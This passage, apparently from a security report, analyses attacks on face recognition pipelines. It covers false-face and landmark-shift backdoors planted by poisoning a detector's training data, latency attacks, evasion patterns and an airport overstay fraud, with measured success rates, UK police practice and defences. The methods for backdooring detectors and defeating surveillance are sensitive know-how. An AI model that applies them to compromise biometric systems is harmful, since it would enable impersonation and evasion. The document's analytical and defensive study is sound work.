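In a false-face attack, someone deliberately causes the kind of error the detector made with the lamp in the invented example. The attacker may not need prior knowledge of the detector. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that, without such knowledge, made several common object detectors and Google's Vision API report objects that weren't there.

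The system makes a template from the false face as it would from a real one. The template doesn't describe a person, but the same object will probably produce similar templates each time, because crops of it look alike.

If the list contains only photographs of people, a repeatable template is of little use to an attacker. A false face in a shopping street would most likely match nobody and add one to the count of "faces seen". But if someone has enrolled the object, anyone who shows it to the camera may match that entry.

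### Crops with the eyes in the wrong place

In a landmark-shift attack, wrong landmarks cause alignment to distort a good picture. Le Roux and colleagues' system aligns faces so that the eyes are at 30% and 70% of the crop's width, or about 45 pixels apart in a crop 112 pixels wide. If the detector reports landmarks that are rotated by 20 degrees, alignment rotates the picture to level them, which tilts the real face by 20 degrees and leaves one eye about 15 pixels higher than the other. If the false eye positions are also too close together, alignment enlarges the face and may cut off part of it.

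The effect on matching depends on whether the enrolled picture was also attacked. If that picture is aligned correctly, the tilted crop will probably be less similar to it, and the system may miss the person. If the same attack has distorted both pictures, they may resemble each other even though they show different people. Le Roux and colleagues measured only the second case.

### How a backdoor gets into a detector

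Researchers usually create a hiding attack by taking a trained detector and calculating a pattern that misleads it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses a trigger pattern first, and the detector learns to respond to it during training.

*BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated four backdoors in two general object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. One, the forerunner of the false-face attack, made the detector report an object where there was only a trigger. Another made the detector miss a real object, so a backdoor can also serve as a hiding attack. The other two changed the labels the detector gave to objects. Further training on clean pictures did not remove the backdoors.

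In a doctoral thesis on backdoors in face recognition, Unnervik (2024) names two ways an attacker can insert one: changing the training set or changing the network's weights.

The first way is to poison the training data. Developers often get a detector's training pictures from someone else. An attacker who controls some of the pictures takes a clean picture *x* with its annotations *y* and replaces the pair with

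(*x*′, *y*′) = (*T*(*x*), *A*(*y*))

where *T* adds the trigger and *A* changes the annotations. For a false-face backdoor, *A* marks the trigger as a face. For a landmark-shift backdoor, *A* keeps the box around the real face and moves its landmarks. Training then minimises the error *L* of the detector *f* over both kinds of picture:

Σ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) over clean pictures + Σ *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*′) over poisoned pictures

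The network can make both sums small at once because the trigger doesn't appear in the clean pictures. It learns to find faces normally and to behave differently when the trigger is present.

The second way is to supply a finished model. The buyer receives the weights but never sees the training data, so the attacker can poison as much of it as they like or alter the training procedure. Unnervik argues that third parties increasingly provide deep learning as a service, which leaves users with less control and oversight. Even an honest supplier can pass on a backdoor if someone else has poisoned its training data. All the detector backdoors in the experiments below came from poisoned data.

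### Normal until the trigger appears

*Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) showed that false-face backdoors work on face detectors and demonstrated what it describes as the first landmark-shift attack. Le Roux and colleagues repeated both attacks in *SoK*, their study of complete systems (latest version January 2026). They trained a smaller and a larger version of RetinaFace for that study, each with several triggers.

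| Detector | Average precision on clean pictures | Success of false-face backdoors | Success of landmark-shift backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, no backdoor | 97.8% | | |
| Smaller, with a backdoor | 97.9–98.7% | 76.6–99.3% | 87.3–99.3% |
| Larger, no backdoor | 99.0% | | |
| Larger, with a backdoor | 98.5–98.7% | 87.7–98.2% | 97.5–99.6% |

The table leaves out the success rate of one landmark-shift backdoor, which the larger detector failed to learn. On pictures without the trigger, the backdoored detectors scored within about a percentage point of the clean ones, and the smaller backdoored detectors scored slightly higher. A buyer who tested such a detector on ordinary photographs would therefore not notice the backdoor.

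The success rates for landmark shift use a loose criterion. An attack counts as successful if the reported landmarks lie closer to the attacker's false positions than to those MTCNN finds, so they need to move only a little more than halfway. One backdoor succeeded 87.3% of the time by this measure but hardly moved the landmarks in a complete system. Their average distance from MTCNN's landmarks was 20.2 with the trigger, compared with 14.9 on clean pictures. The most effective landmark-shift backdoor produced an average distance of 125.7.

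### From the detector to a false match

To test whether these attacks carry through to face recognition, Le Roux and colleagues combined two detectors, two liveness checks and five recognisers into 20 pipelines. They tested 15 attack scenarios, with at most one backdoored component per pipeline. An accomplice enrols while showing the trigger. A different person then shows the same trigger, and the attack succeeds if the system matches the two as the same person. For the detector backdoors, the researchers digitally inserted triggers into 2,048 photographs of live faces, producing about 2.1 million pairs of different people.

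Their measure of success is the survival rate:

survival rate = *D* × *L* × *R*

*D* is the detector's average precision on pictures with the trigger. *L* is the share of detected faces that the liveness check accepts as live. *R* is the share of pairs of different people that the recogniser wrongly matches, counting only faces accepted as live.

The best-known result comes from a landmark-shift backdoor in the smaller detector, combined with a liveness check called AENet and a recogniser called MobileFaceNet, both free of backdoors:

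0.974 × 0.976 × 0.983 = 0.934

Out of 1,000 attempts, the detector would detect 974 faces, the liveness check would accept about 951, and the recogniser would wrongly match about 934. These figures are approximate because average precision is not quite the share of faces found.

The rate also includes the detector and the liveness check only once, although the accomplice must also get past both at enrolment. If each person had a single try and the two tries were independent, the whole plan would succeed about 89% of the time. Under the same assumptions, the survival rate of the false-face attack in the same pipeline would fall from 71.8% to about 52%. The rates would fall much less if the accomplice could try again at enrolment.

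The next table repeats both attacks with the other liveness check, MobileNetV2, and the same detector and recogniser.

| Attack | Liveness check | *D* | *L* | *R* | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark shift | AENet | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Landmark shift | MobileNetV2 | 97.4% | 1.6% | 55.2% | 0.9% |
| False face | AENet | 99.9% | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% |
| False face | MobileNetV2 | 99.9% | 74.2% | 99.2% | 73.5% |

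The landmark-shift attack's survival rate depended far more on the liveness check than on the recogniser. Across all five recognisers, it was 82.9% to 93.9% with AENet and 0.7% to 1.0% with MobileNetV2. The false-face attack's survival rate was 68% to 76% in all ten of these pipelines, but it was lower with other triggers. With one of those, it was 32.5% with AENet and 1.9% with MobileNetV2.

Le Roux and colleagues suggest that the misaligned crops are unlike anything in the later models' training data. That would explain why the two checks disagree so strongly, since neither was trained on such images. The 93.4% is therefore a result for one liveness check, and an engineer can't assume it applies to another product.

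The liveness figures are also questionable because, in the complete system, AENet wrongly rejected 96% of clean, live faces and MobileNetV2 rejected 85%. On their own test pictures, their error rates had been 2.8% and 4.5%. The study does not explain the difference, but the crops in the complete system may have differed from those the checks had been trained on. A check that rejects so many honest users would be unusable at a door, and one adjusted to accept them might also treat the attacks differently.

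Attacks on the other components faced the same liveness checks, so the results can still be compared. In the pipeline with AENet and MobileFaceNet, the highest survival rate was 71.3% for a backdoor in the recogniser and 82.5% for one in the liveness check. A trigger meant for the recogniser must first get past the earlier components. One such trigger produced a false match in 97.8% of the pairs that reached the recogniser, but the liveness check stopped about four in five of the faces that carried it, so its survival rate was 19.8%. An attacker who can poison only one model may do as well with the detector as with the recogniser, even though the recogniser decides identity.

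### Doors, streets and printed triggers

These results apply to access control. The attack needs an accomplice who can enrol while showing a trigger, and a company employee could conceivably do this. A police force chooses its own watchlist pictures, so an attacker would struggle to get a trigger onto the list. A wanted person also has no reason to match anyone.

That person would want to avoid a match, and Le Roux and colleagues explicitly exclude evasion. A landmark-shift backdoor might well prevent a match by distorting the street picture while the watchlist picture stays correctly aligned. Their survival rates can't be used to estimate how often this would work, because both pictures in their tests carry the trigger.

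The study also uses single photographs, without a tracker. Trackers tend to smooth out a detector's brief errors, so a false face that appears in only a few scattered frames might never become a track. Gu and colleagues cite earlier research on driving software in which an attack on the detector might have to succeed more than 98% of the time to change the tracker's output.

Le Roux and colleagues tried printed triggers in front of a webcam. The false-face attack had a survival rate above 95% when the accomplice and the attacker used the same pattern. The landmark-shift attack was less reliable, with the landmarks flickering between the correct and false positions, and the team did not calculate a survival rate for it.

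Flickering in video may not stop someone from matching an accomplice, because one frame with the false landmarks can be enough if the system uses it. It is a bigger problem for someone trying to avoid recognition, who needs the landmarks to be wrong in every frame that would give a usable crop. The wearer of a hiding patch has the same difficulty.

Time may also weaken a printed trigger. In a separate test with a backdoored recogniser and a physical trigger, the survival rate was about 70% for pictures taken on the same day and about 20% for pictures taken on different days. Le Roux and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting. They give no such comparison for false faces, where the delay could matter because an accomplice would normally enrol some time before the attacker arrives.

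### Too many faces to process

False detections can also do harm by their number alone. In a latency attack, the attacker tries to slow a system by giving it more work. Early latency attacks had little effect on image models. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) explains that researchers therefore turned to attacking overlap removal, the step in which a detector deletes duplicate boxes.

In the worst case, overlap removal compares every box with every other, which for *n* boxes means

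*n*(*n* − 1) / 2 comparisons

so ten times as many boxes can mean about a hundred times as many comparisons. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, calculated a change to the picture that filled this step with non-existent objects while the detector continued to report the real ones, so that the attack would go unnoticed for longer. *Overload* (2023) studied the problem on small computers built into devices and, according to Gu and colleagues, increased the processing time for one picture up to tenfold.

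More recent results show smaller slowdowns. Gu and colleagues describe an attack called Groundswell that raised the number of boxes entering overlap removal from 101 to about 19,000, which in the worst case raises the number of comparisons from 5,050 to 180 million. But the total time per frame rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds on a fast graphics chip, which can make many comparisons at once. The detector also found only 18% of the objects it had found before, so a similar attack on a face system would hide most of the real faces as well as slow the system down.

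Gu and colleagues also report that Monteuuis and colleagues re-tested four older attacks on 15 versions of the YOLO object detector. The attacks did not carry over from one version or size of YOLO to another. Monteuuis and colleagues concluded that the attacks could delay a detector by less than a tenth of a second if overlap removal ran on a graphics chip. On an ordinary processor, the delay could reach two seconds with the older YOLOv5 but stayed under half a second with YOLOv8, which passes fewer boxes to this step. They calculated these delays from timings with artificial boxes and did not time each attack on each machine.

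Face detectors have a similar limit. SCRFD has 16,800 candidate boxes for a 640-by-640-pixel frame, so an attack can send at most that many to overlap removal. A camera running the detector on its own weak processor would still be more exposed than a server with a graphics chip.

The tracker is easier to overload. To match new detections to existing tracks, it compares every possible pair, so *M* tracks and *N* detections require *M* × *N* comparisons in each frame. False tracks also remain for a while after the false detections stop, so they accumulate. In one test of the SlowTrack attack, the average number of tracks rose from about 20 to 1,678, and the tracker's time per frame rose from 3.3 to 139.9 milliseconds, exceeding the 40 milliseconds available per frame at 25 frames a second.

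Detectors that need no overlap removal don't solve this problem. An attack called TrackFlood left the speed of such detectors unchanged but slowed the tracker that uses their output. With a faint change to the picture and one common tracker, the whole system took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long. With a much stronger change and a different tracker, it took up to 13.5 times as long.

Backdoors can also cause overload. Gu and colleagues describe a backdoor that slows the removal of overlapping detections when a trigger appears, but leaves the detector accurate on clean images.

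In a face recognition system, false faces also add work at the template stage. If the system made a template for every detection, seven false faces would use up the 40 milliseconds available for each frame at the slowest speed Trueface lists, 6 milliseconds per template. At the fastest, 0.17 milliseconds, it would take about 235 false faces. Both numbers are far below the thousands of boxes needed to slow overlap removal. With one template per track, the extra work would be much smaller, unless the false faces kept starting new tracks. Comparing the extra templates with the watchlist would add little work.

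This arithmetic can't replace a test, and none of the attacks on detectors and trackers that Gu and colleagues compare targets a face system. Most target general object detectors or driving software. Gu and colleagues also stress that slowing a model doesn't necessarily make the system fail. That depends on how much spare time the system has, whether it limits the number of detections, and what it does with late results.

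For a live watchlist, a limit on the number of faces kept can cause misses. If the software keeps only the highest-scoring faces, high-scoring false faces could displace real ones, and a wanted person could pass without the software creating a template, even though the detector had found their face. A large crowd of real people could cause the same problem. This may have contributed to the lower identification rate in denser crowds in the National Physical Laboratory's 2022 test, but people blocking one another from view could alone explain the drop.

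## What changes in the whole system when detection is defeated

The face detector is arguably the most damaging place to fail, because later stages receive only what it passes on and can't correct its mistakes. A missed face looks like an empty scene, so nobody knows there was a mistake. When the recogniser fails to match a face, a crop and a template remain for a later search, but a missed face leaves neither. By this argument, an attacker who can choose which stage to attack will target the detector.

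Each of these claims is partly right. How true each one is depends less on the detector than on what data the operator keeps and what the system does when it has no face to compare.

### People who see the whole frame

A recogniser cannot correct a missed detection, because it never receives an image of the face. The people who run the system can still look at the whole frame, and they may need to see less of a face than software does. Wilber and colleagues cite an experiment by Scheirer and colleagues in which people found faces with 60% accuracy when as little as a quarter of the face was visible. Google's photo program Picasa needed 60% of the face to be visible to reach about the same accuracy. The experiment is at least ten years old, and detectors have improved since.

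Under British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), written for a pilot on the railways, an operator watches the screen while officers near the camera, in uniform or plain clothes, respond to alerts. If the detector misses a man with a scarf over his face, an officer may still notice him. Recognising him is much harder, because the policy describes watchlists of several hundred to a few thousand people, far more faces than an officer can remember. The officers also work mainly from alerts, and without one they have no prompt to look at this man rather than anyone else. Grother and colleagues add that reviewers get bored when alerts are rare.

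Officers at a deployment sometimes make arrests without an alert from the software. In three operations in Suffolk in August 2026, police made four arrests, two of them during a deployment that produced no alerts, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. The officers may not have recognised wanted people whom the software missed, since police on a busy street have other reasons to arrest someone.

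Software that works from the whole frame has a similar limit. A person detector can find the man's body, so the operator knows that somebody is there but not who it is. The claim about later stages is therefore right about identity, because other observers can notice the man but usually can't identify him without giving the recogniser a picture of his face.

### Misses that nobody notices

Wilber and colleagues focus on the detector partly because a missed face attracts no attention. People often take pictures without faces, so one in which the detector finds none looks normal.

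A police camera usually points at a crowd, where one hidden face is much harder to notice than a detector that has stopped finding faces altogether. The operator would soon suspect a fault if no faces were detected. But suppose 1,000 people walk past and the system ordinarily fails to acquire 60 of them, which is close to the upper limit from the National Physical Laboratory's test of NEC's software. If one more person hides from the detector, the total rises to 61. Even if each person had the same independent chance of being missed, the total would typically vary by seven or eight from one crowd of 1,000 to the next. Comparing the number of bodies with the number of faces over a whole deployment could therefore reveal a broken camera, but not one hidden person. Checking each body separately for a face could flag that person, but it would also flag the other 60.

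With a watchlist, however, a failed match is nearly as hard to notice as a missed face, because "no match" is the right answer for almost everyone who passes. If the recogniser receives a wanted man's face and scores it too low, the operator sees nothing, just as they would for anyone not on the list.

British Transport Police define a missed match as a case where someone on the watchlist passes and the software raises no alert, and explain that "the system decided there was no match". When the detector misses a face, there is no such decision, because the software never compares the face with the watchlist. The force's register of deployments doesn't show the difference. It lists the make-up of the watchlist, the true and false alerts and their outcomes, and neither a hidden face nor a failed match adds anything to it. The only figure that might differ is the count of "faces seen" that some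 forces publish, which would be one higher for the failed match.

Testers can find some of these misses. The College of Policing's *Terminology*, part of the guidance for British forces, describes a "blue watchlist" of known people, such as police staff, who walk through the crowd during a deployment. Because the testers know who passed, they can count the misses. This measures how often the system misses ordinary faces, but it wouldn't reveal a hiding pattern or a backdoor trigger that none of these people are wearing.

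### What a stored template is worth

NIST's results from the transport terminus suggest how much a later search could recover. With 480 people enrolled and a strict matching threshold, the best algorithm missed about 20% of the actors. Grother and colleagues also scored it as an investigator would use it, with no threshold and a human reviewer to judge the results. An actor then counted as found if the right person came first on the list of candidates, and the miss rate fell to 14%.

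About six of every 100 actors had templates good enough to put the right name first but too weak to raise an alert. With 48,000 people enrolled, the number was nine, because removing the alert threshold cut the miss rate from 35% to 26%. The system could still identify these people from a stored template. Removing the threshold doesn't help with a person whose face the detector missed, because that person has no template.

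Better watchlist pictures can reduce the number of failed matches. When Grother and colleagues enrolled three views of each person instead of one, the share of actors missing from the top ten candidates fell from 19% to 10% for one supplier, but only from 4% to 3% for the supplier with the fewest misses.

The College of Policing notes that a new algorithm needs new templates, made from the original images. To search again with a better recogniser, the police would therefore need the crop or the video.

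The difference between a failed match and a missed face matters most in systems that store templates for later searches. Grother and colleagues give the example of a traveller who claims asylum at an airport. Officials may want to know which aircraft the traveller arrived on, so they search that day's airport video for their face. The officials can check many candidates by eye, so even a weak match may be enough. But if the detector missed the traveller, no template was stored for the search to find, and someone has to go through the video.

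### What British police keep

The live systems of British police store very little. British Transport Police's software immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who doesn't cause an alert. If there is an alert, the force deletes the related data within 24 hours unless it needs the data for an investigation or a complaint. It also deletes the watchlist within 24 hours of the end of the deployment. Suffolk's system automatically deletes images that don't match. Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality* reports that the government stressed the same practice when it responded to a public consultation in November 2026.

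Under these rules, the two failures have almost the same result. If a wanted man's face scores too low, his crop and template are deleted as soon as the software has finished comparing them. The police then have no more biometric data on him than on a man the detector missed.

Both men are still in the camera footage. British Transport Police keep it for up to 31 days, or longer if they need it as evidence, for a complaint or for an approved test. They require a review of each deployment within 31 days, so the footage may already be gone if the review takes place near the deadline.

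Keeping the crops would help investigators but seriously intrude on people's privacy. The three operations in Suffolk recorded 82,590 faces, although the software may have counted some people more than once. If the police had kept every crop in case the recogniser had missed someone, they would have stored pictures of a great many people they weren't looking for.

The rules on police facial recognition may change. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, published on 4 November 2026, announced new legislation and an independent watchdog. The watchdog will have the power to pause deployments, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

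### Searching the footage again

With recorded video, an investigator can correct both a failed match and a missed detection, but the missed detection takes more work. A failed match can be retried in the same software with a lower matching threshold. Running the same detector with the same settings on the same frames will normally miss the face again, so the investigator has to relax the detection settings, use another detector or find the face by eye.

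A different detector may well find a face that the first one missed. NEC's software identified some participants whom Corsight's had missed in the same police video, although Corsight's may have detected some of those faces and failed to match them.

A person can also step in when the detector fails. The Metropolitan Police policy for searching recorded images lets the user select a face manually before the software makes a template. Wilber and colleagues describe a cruder method for partly covered faces, in which a forensic investigator copies parts of other people's faces over the covered areas until the detector finds a face. This makes recognition less accurate, presumably because the template then partly describes somebody else.

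Finding a face that the detector missed can take considerably more work. At Leytonstone High Road, the Metropolitan Police's software detected an estimated 1,699 faces in just over four hours. If it had saved a crop of each, a reviewer could have looked at them all in under an hour, at two seconds per picture. To find a missed face, the reviewer would have to watch the video itself, probably with many people in view at once.

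Someone who hides their face from a police camera may have shown it to a shop's camera a few minutes earlier. The Metropolitan Police also search images from CCTV, mobile phones and members of the public.

A later search can't replace a live alert. Grother and colleagues point out that a shop gains little from learning at the end of the day that a known thief came in. When a live watchlist system misses someone, the main harm is that officers don't stop that person, whether the detector or the recogniser failed.

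### One loading bridge, three uses

The consequences of a miss depend more on the system's purpose than on which component caused the miss. Grother and colleagues illustrate this with a camera above the bridge passengers use to board an aircraft. The airport can use the camera to keep wanted people off the plane, admit only ticket holders, or confirm that foreign visitors have left the country.

When the system is searching for people on a watchlist, it does nothing if it misses a face. A wanted passenger boards like everyone else, and staff have no reason to check them more closely.

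When face recognition is used for access control, a failure to detect a face stops the person instead of letting them pass unnoticed. A gate stays shut until the system finds a match, so a passenger with a hidden face can't get through without help. In NIST's test on a simulated bridge, the best algorithm missed 6% of the people enrolled. At that rate, about 29 of 480 enrolled passengers on an aircraft would need help from staff, which would delay boarding. Needing help would also draw attention to anyone hiding their face.

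When a system refuses someone because it detects no face, security depends on the check that follows. At airport passport gates, one immigration officer typically watches five gates and can open them by hand or send a traveller to the ordinary desk. Hiding from the camera gains the traveller nothing if the officer examines the passport and the face carefully, but if the officer lets people through because the camera often fails, the traveller gets in just as if the face had matched.

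False matches, by contrast, matter less in a search for a wanted person than at a gate that opens without a review. The 6% miss rate came from a threshold that allowed ten false positives among 480 passengers, or about 2%. Grother and colleagues think officers searching for a wanted person could review ten pairs of pictures during boarding. The same threshold would be too loose for a gate, since access control systems normally allow a false positive rate of at most 0.1%.

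### A false claim to have left the country

When the airport uses the camera to confirm exits, everyone boards whatever the result. The system compares passengers' faces with the photographs of visa holders, and a match confirms that a visitor has left the country.

Grother and colleagues describe how a visitor who wants to overstay could exploit a detection failure. A confederate boards the plane in his place and looks down at a mobile phone while walking under the camera. The detector finds no usable face, so the system doesn't confirm the exit, but the airline's passenger list shows that someone travelled under the visitor's name. The visitor can later leave and return. If officials ask why the camera has no record of his first departure, he can point to the passenger list.

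His story is believable because honest passengers have the same gap in their records. At the 6% miss rate, about 29 of 480 enrolled passengers would leave without a confirmed exit. That rate came from favourable conditions, where a device drew passengers' eyes to the camera and a bottleneck made them wait.

In this case, a missed face can help the fraud more than a failed match would. If the confederate looks up, the system captures a face that doesn't match the visitor's photograph, so it still can't confirm the exit. But if the system keeps its crops, an official who later doubts the story can go through the few hundred faces from that flight and find one that belongs to none of the listed passengers, with no sign of the visitor's. If the detector missed the confederate, the official can't rule out that the missed face was the visitor's.

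An unmatched face wouldn't by itself expose the fraud. If the system enrols only visa holders, everybody else on the plane will normally match no one, and Grother and colleagues assume that visa holders may make up from 10% to 90% of the passengers. To expose the fraud, the official would have to suspect this visitor and check the pictures before the airport deleted them.

A false match would help the visitor even more, since the system would then confirm that he had left. But it is harder to arrange, because the confederate would have to match one particular photograph. A missed detection requires no such match, because the backup record contains a name but no face.

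By contrast, Biometric Update describes a UK government plan to use live face recognition for general immigration enforcement, partly to identify people who try to re-enter the country unlawfully. This is a watchlist search, so if the system missed a face, officials wouldn't have even an unconfirmed exit to question.

### Five failures compared

The table below compares five ways a system can fail. The first three begin in the detector, while in the last two the detector works and the recogniser makes the error. The column on traces assumes that the police delete unmatched data at once, as British forces do. Access control systems differ in what they record.

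| Failure | Effect on a watchlist search | Effect on access control | Trace left | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face hidden | No alert, and the wanted person walks past | The door normally stays shut | Street: footage only. Door: perhaps a record of a failed attempt | Street: someone who watches the scene. Door: staff and the person refused |
| False face | Usually no alert, but extra searches and sometimes a false alert | Usually no entry, unless an accomplice has enrolled the same object | A higher count of faces; a picture of the object if there is an alert or an entry record | An officer who reviews the alert, or anyone who inspects the enrolled pictures |
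| Landmarks shifted | Probably no alert if the watchlist picture is correctly aligned | Refusal, or wrongful entry if an accomplice enrolled with the same trigger | A distorted crop, which the police delete at once if there is no alert | Someone who looks at the aligned crop instead of the original picture |
| Match evaded | No alert, and the wanted person walks past | The door normally stays shut | A crop and a template, which the police delete at once; footage | Street: almost nobody. Door: staff and the person refused |
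| Match forged | A false alert, and officers may stop the wrong person | The wrong person gets in | Both pictures, or an entry under someone else's name | Street: the officer who compares the pictures. Door: perhaps only the person whose name appears |

For someone on the list, hiding the face and evading the match have the same effect in the second and third columns. Whether anyone notices the failure depends on how the system is used. Someone the system fails to identify walks past a street camera unnoticed but is visibly stuck outside a locked door. A forged match is conspicuous on the street because it prompts an officer to look at the screen, but at an unattended door it looks like an ordinary entry.

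Officers who check matches do not reliably catch false ones. In January 2026, police arrested a software engineer from Southampton and held him for nearly ten hours after a search of recorded images wrongly linked him to a burglary suspect. Thames Valley Police said officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest, according to Biometric Update. This error was accidental, but a forged match would face the same kind of check.

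Landmark shift is hard to classify because it can cause either a miss or a false match. It may also be hard to see. If the reviewing officer is shown the original street image, the face looks normal. The distortion appears only in the aligned crop made for the recogniser, which the officer may never see.

### Which part an attacker would choose

Singh and colleagues point out that if a surveillance system has no alarm for missing faces, a person can pass a street camera unidentified by evading either the detector or the recogniser. In their tests, attacks on each component succeeded equally often, so the results give no reason to prefer the detector as a target.

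An attack that hides a face from the detector doesn't depend on which photograph the police hold. But an attack on the recogniser leaves the face detectable, so a check for bodies without faces won't flag it. If the operator runs such a check, the detector may be the worse target for an attacker.

Many people would need neither kind of attack to avoid recognition. Grother and colleagues note that bank robbers have hidden their faces with hats, glasses, masks and lowered heads since CCTV arrived, and that such methods can be completely effective. But the person has to know where the cameras are or keep hiding all the time. An openly announced deployment makes the cameras easier to locate. British Transport Police, for example, put up signs and mount their camera on a bright yellow mast.

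A disguise that defeats software can also attract people's attention. Wilber and colleagues warn that wearing unusual glasses or make-up makes a person more distinctive, and that people remember and recognise distinctive faces more easily. The hiding patches that Ma and colleagues tested were large enough for bystanders to notice. Attracting attention is a drawback beside a police van with officers around it, but it may matter less under the fixed cameras planned for London's West End, which officers will monitor remotely.

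By contrast, someone who wants to enter a building as another person needs the detector to find a face. Singh and colleagues calculated patterns that imitated another person while keeping the face detectable. In their digital test of five people, the attack succeeded every time for four and two times out of three for the fifth.

An attacker who can plant a backdoor during training can still compromise the system through the detector, as Le Roux and colleagues did with landmark shift. They also tested an attack that needs no backdoor, in which an accomplice enrols while wearing a specially calculated mask pattern and the attacker later wears the same pattern. This attack's survival rates were comparable to those of small backdoor triggers, although the pattern was larger and more conspicuous.

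Both of these attacks rely on an accomplice. Le Roux and colleagues also tried to make a backdoored recogniser match the attacker with innocent people who had enrolled normally, but this succeeded at most 15.2% of the time. An attacker without a cooperative insider therefore gains little from these attacks.

Attacking the detector makes sense mainly when the attacker wants to avoid a match, doesn't know what pictures the police hold, and expects nobody to watch the scene. Even then, the attacker has to evade detection in every frame that would give the recogniser a usable crop of the face.

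### A person looking down at a phone

A woman who looks at her phone as she walks under the camera can have the same effect as a hiding attack, such as wearing a pattern designed to defeat the detector. If no usable face reaches the recogniser, a street system raises no alert, and only the footage shows that she was there. If she is on the watchlist, the police miss her.

At a door, an honest person whose face goes undetected is easier to tell apart from an attacker. The door stays shut, she looks up, and the system tries again. Someone wearing a pattern that hides their face from the detector can also try again, but has to remove the pattern to be recognised. On the loading bridge there is no second try, so an honest passenger looking at a phone leaves the same gap in the records as the overstayer's accomplice, and the video shows both of them looking at their phones.

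The table therefore describes failures without showing whether they were deliberate, which limits what an operator can conclude from a missing face. Grother and colleagues assume that about 10,000 people pass each camera in a transport terminus per day. If 5% of them keep their heads down and one of those 500 is hiding on purpose, officers who stopped everyone without a detected face would also stop 499 people who were probably just reading messages.

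## Ways to notice or survive a detection failure

A system that detects only faces has no record of the people whose faces it missed. It can create one by also running a person detector and checking whether each detected body has a matching face detection.

### Bodies without faces

The software tracks each body through the scene and matches every detected face to a body. When a person leaves the view, the software flags their track if it never captured a usable face. It has to wait until then because nearly everyone appears in some frames without a usable face.

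This check would quickly expose a detector that works badly for everyone. Grother and colleagues noted a few cases in which an algorithm reported fewer faces than there were actors to find. One hidden person is much harder to pick out. Suppose 1,000 innocent people and one person in disguise pass a camera in an hour, with these invented numbers:

| Why no usable face reached the recogniser | People per hour |
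|---|---|
| Looking down at a phone | 25 |
| Head turned away, or face behind someone else | 20 |
| Mask, scarf or low hat, worn for ordinary reasons | 10 |
| Detector error on a visible face | 5 |
| Disguise meant to defeat the detector | 1 |

The check raises 61 alarms an hour, and only one is correct. An operator who spends 30 seconds on each alarm is busy for half of every hour. Stopping each person for five minutes would occupy five officers full-time.

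If *n* innocent people pass, a share *u* of them has no usable face, and the check flags *h* people who are hiding, then

share of alarms that are right = *h* / (*h* + *u* · *n*)

In the example, this is 1/61, or 1.6%. For half the alarms to be right, *u* would have to fall from 6% to 0.1%.

Software that estimates which way a head is pointing could remove the alarms for the 45 people who were looking away or blocked from view. That would leave 16 alarms, and an operator can recognise a scarf at a glance. But the software would also remove the alarm for anyone who hides their face by looking at a phone, and it may not work on a disguised head.

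The same check is more useful at a door or a boarding bridge, because staff can ask people to look up. On NIST's simulated bridge, they would have to ask at most about 29 of 480 passengers, which would take little time. This would also stop the overstayer's trick, because his confederate would have to show the camera a face.

The check doesn't detect attacks on the recogniser or shifted landmarks, because in both cases the software still finds a face on the body. It can also miss a hiding attack. Many of the patterns that Yang and colleagues calculated hid the real face but were themselves detected as faces, so the software would count one body and one face. Thys and colleagues showed that printed patches can make the person detector miss people too.

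### More than one camera

A second camera gives the system another chance to detect a face that the first one missed. Grother and colleagues write that carefully placing several cameras can reduce failures to acquire, but that recognition essentially requires a clear line of sight to a sufficiently frontal face.

How much a second camera helps depends on why the first one failed. In the transport terminus, with 48,000 people enrolled and no matching threshold, the best algorithm missed 26% of the actors with one camera, counting failures to acquire. If each camera missed people independently, three cameras would all miss the same person only 0.26³ of the time, or 1.8%. But some people are difficult for every camera. If a share *s* of people is always missed and each camera independently misses a share *r* of the others, then *k* cameras miss

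*s* + (1 − *s*) · *r*ᵏ

The next table keeps the single-camera rate at 26% and varies *s*. The rates for two and three cameras are calculated, not measured.

| Share missed by every camera | One camera | Two cameras | Three cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26% | 6.8% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 26% | 12.8% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 26% | 20.5% | 20.0% |

Many ordinary causes of a missed face are brief. A taller man blocks one camera's view of someone's face but not the next camera's, or a woman looking down at her phone puts it away after 20 metres. Another camera can then detect the face, provided the cameras are far enough apart. Two cameras on the same mast would both miss the woman's face while she was reading.

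A worn disguise moves with the person from camera to camera, so it belongs largely in *s*, but it may work better from some angles than others. Ma and colleagues found their patches less effective when the wearer faced the camera directly, so a head-on camera could detect a face that the others miss. More cameras also give the system more frames in which the disguise can fail.

Lowering a camera can also help. Grother and colleagues compared cameras mounted 2.44 and 1.83 metres above the floor, filming a queue at a sports arena, with 480 people enrolled. The lower position gave fewer misses for all five of the more accurate suppliers. NEC's miss rate fell from 15% to 13%, and 3M Cogent's from 63% to 43%. The miss rate fell least for the better software. In a dense crowd, a lower camera might do worse, because the people in front would block more of its view.

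Each added camera has to detect faces on its own, and each one adds searches. If one camera produces ten false matches a day, three similar cameras will produce about 30 at the same matching threshold. An operator who raises the threshold to get back to ten loses part of the benefit of adding cameras.

### A second detector or a lower threshold

A system can run a second face detector of a different design on the same picture and accept a face if either detector reports it. Tests of complete products suggest that this could help. On the 2022 video from Oxford Street, NEC's software identified participants on 90% of walks and Corsight's on 84%. A system that used both would have identified them on at least 90% of walks, and on all of them if the two products never failed on the same walk. The difference between the products may come partly from their recognisers, though.

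A second detector helps against a calculated pattern only if the pattern doesn't work on both detectors. The newer patches by Ma and colleagues carried over to other detector designs better than the early patterns by Yang and colleagues, so a second detector protects less than the early tests suggested.

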